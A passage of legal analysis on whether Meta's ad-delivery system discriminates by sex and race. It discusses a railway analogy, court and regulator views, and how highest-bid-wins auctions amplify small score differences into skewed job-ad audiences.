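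The analogy has limits. The railways openly separated passengers by race, and the cases against them were decided under a transport law that doesn't apply to Meta. Passengers also knew what they had been refused, while someone who misses an ad usually never finds out. Brody doesn't cite a court that has applied these cases to ad delivery.

Judge Williams's order allows a different reply, that a promise of relevance can itself mislead if race affects the choice of ads. The Dutch Institute answers that learning from behaviour doesn't relieve Meta of its duty to check for stereotyping. Bannor adds that fitting a profile of interests doesn't show that a person is suited to a job.

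Relevance is also only a partial defence in a highest-bid-wins auction. In the earlier example with closely bunched rival bids, the job ad's score was only 4% higher for men than for women, but its audience was 84% men. Even if the platform's predictions were accurate, they would justify only the 4% difference in scores. The platform would also have to justify using the highest-bid-wins rule when proportional allocation would have produced a nearly even split. It could point out that proportional allocation reduces welfare, and a court would then have to weigh that loss against the job ads that women missed.

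Williams didn't discuss the auction rule, and the accounts of the Dutch and French decisions don't mention it either. If *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* reaches discovery, the plaintiff could ask for the auction records that outside auditors lack.
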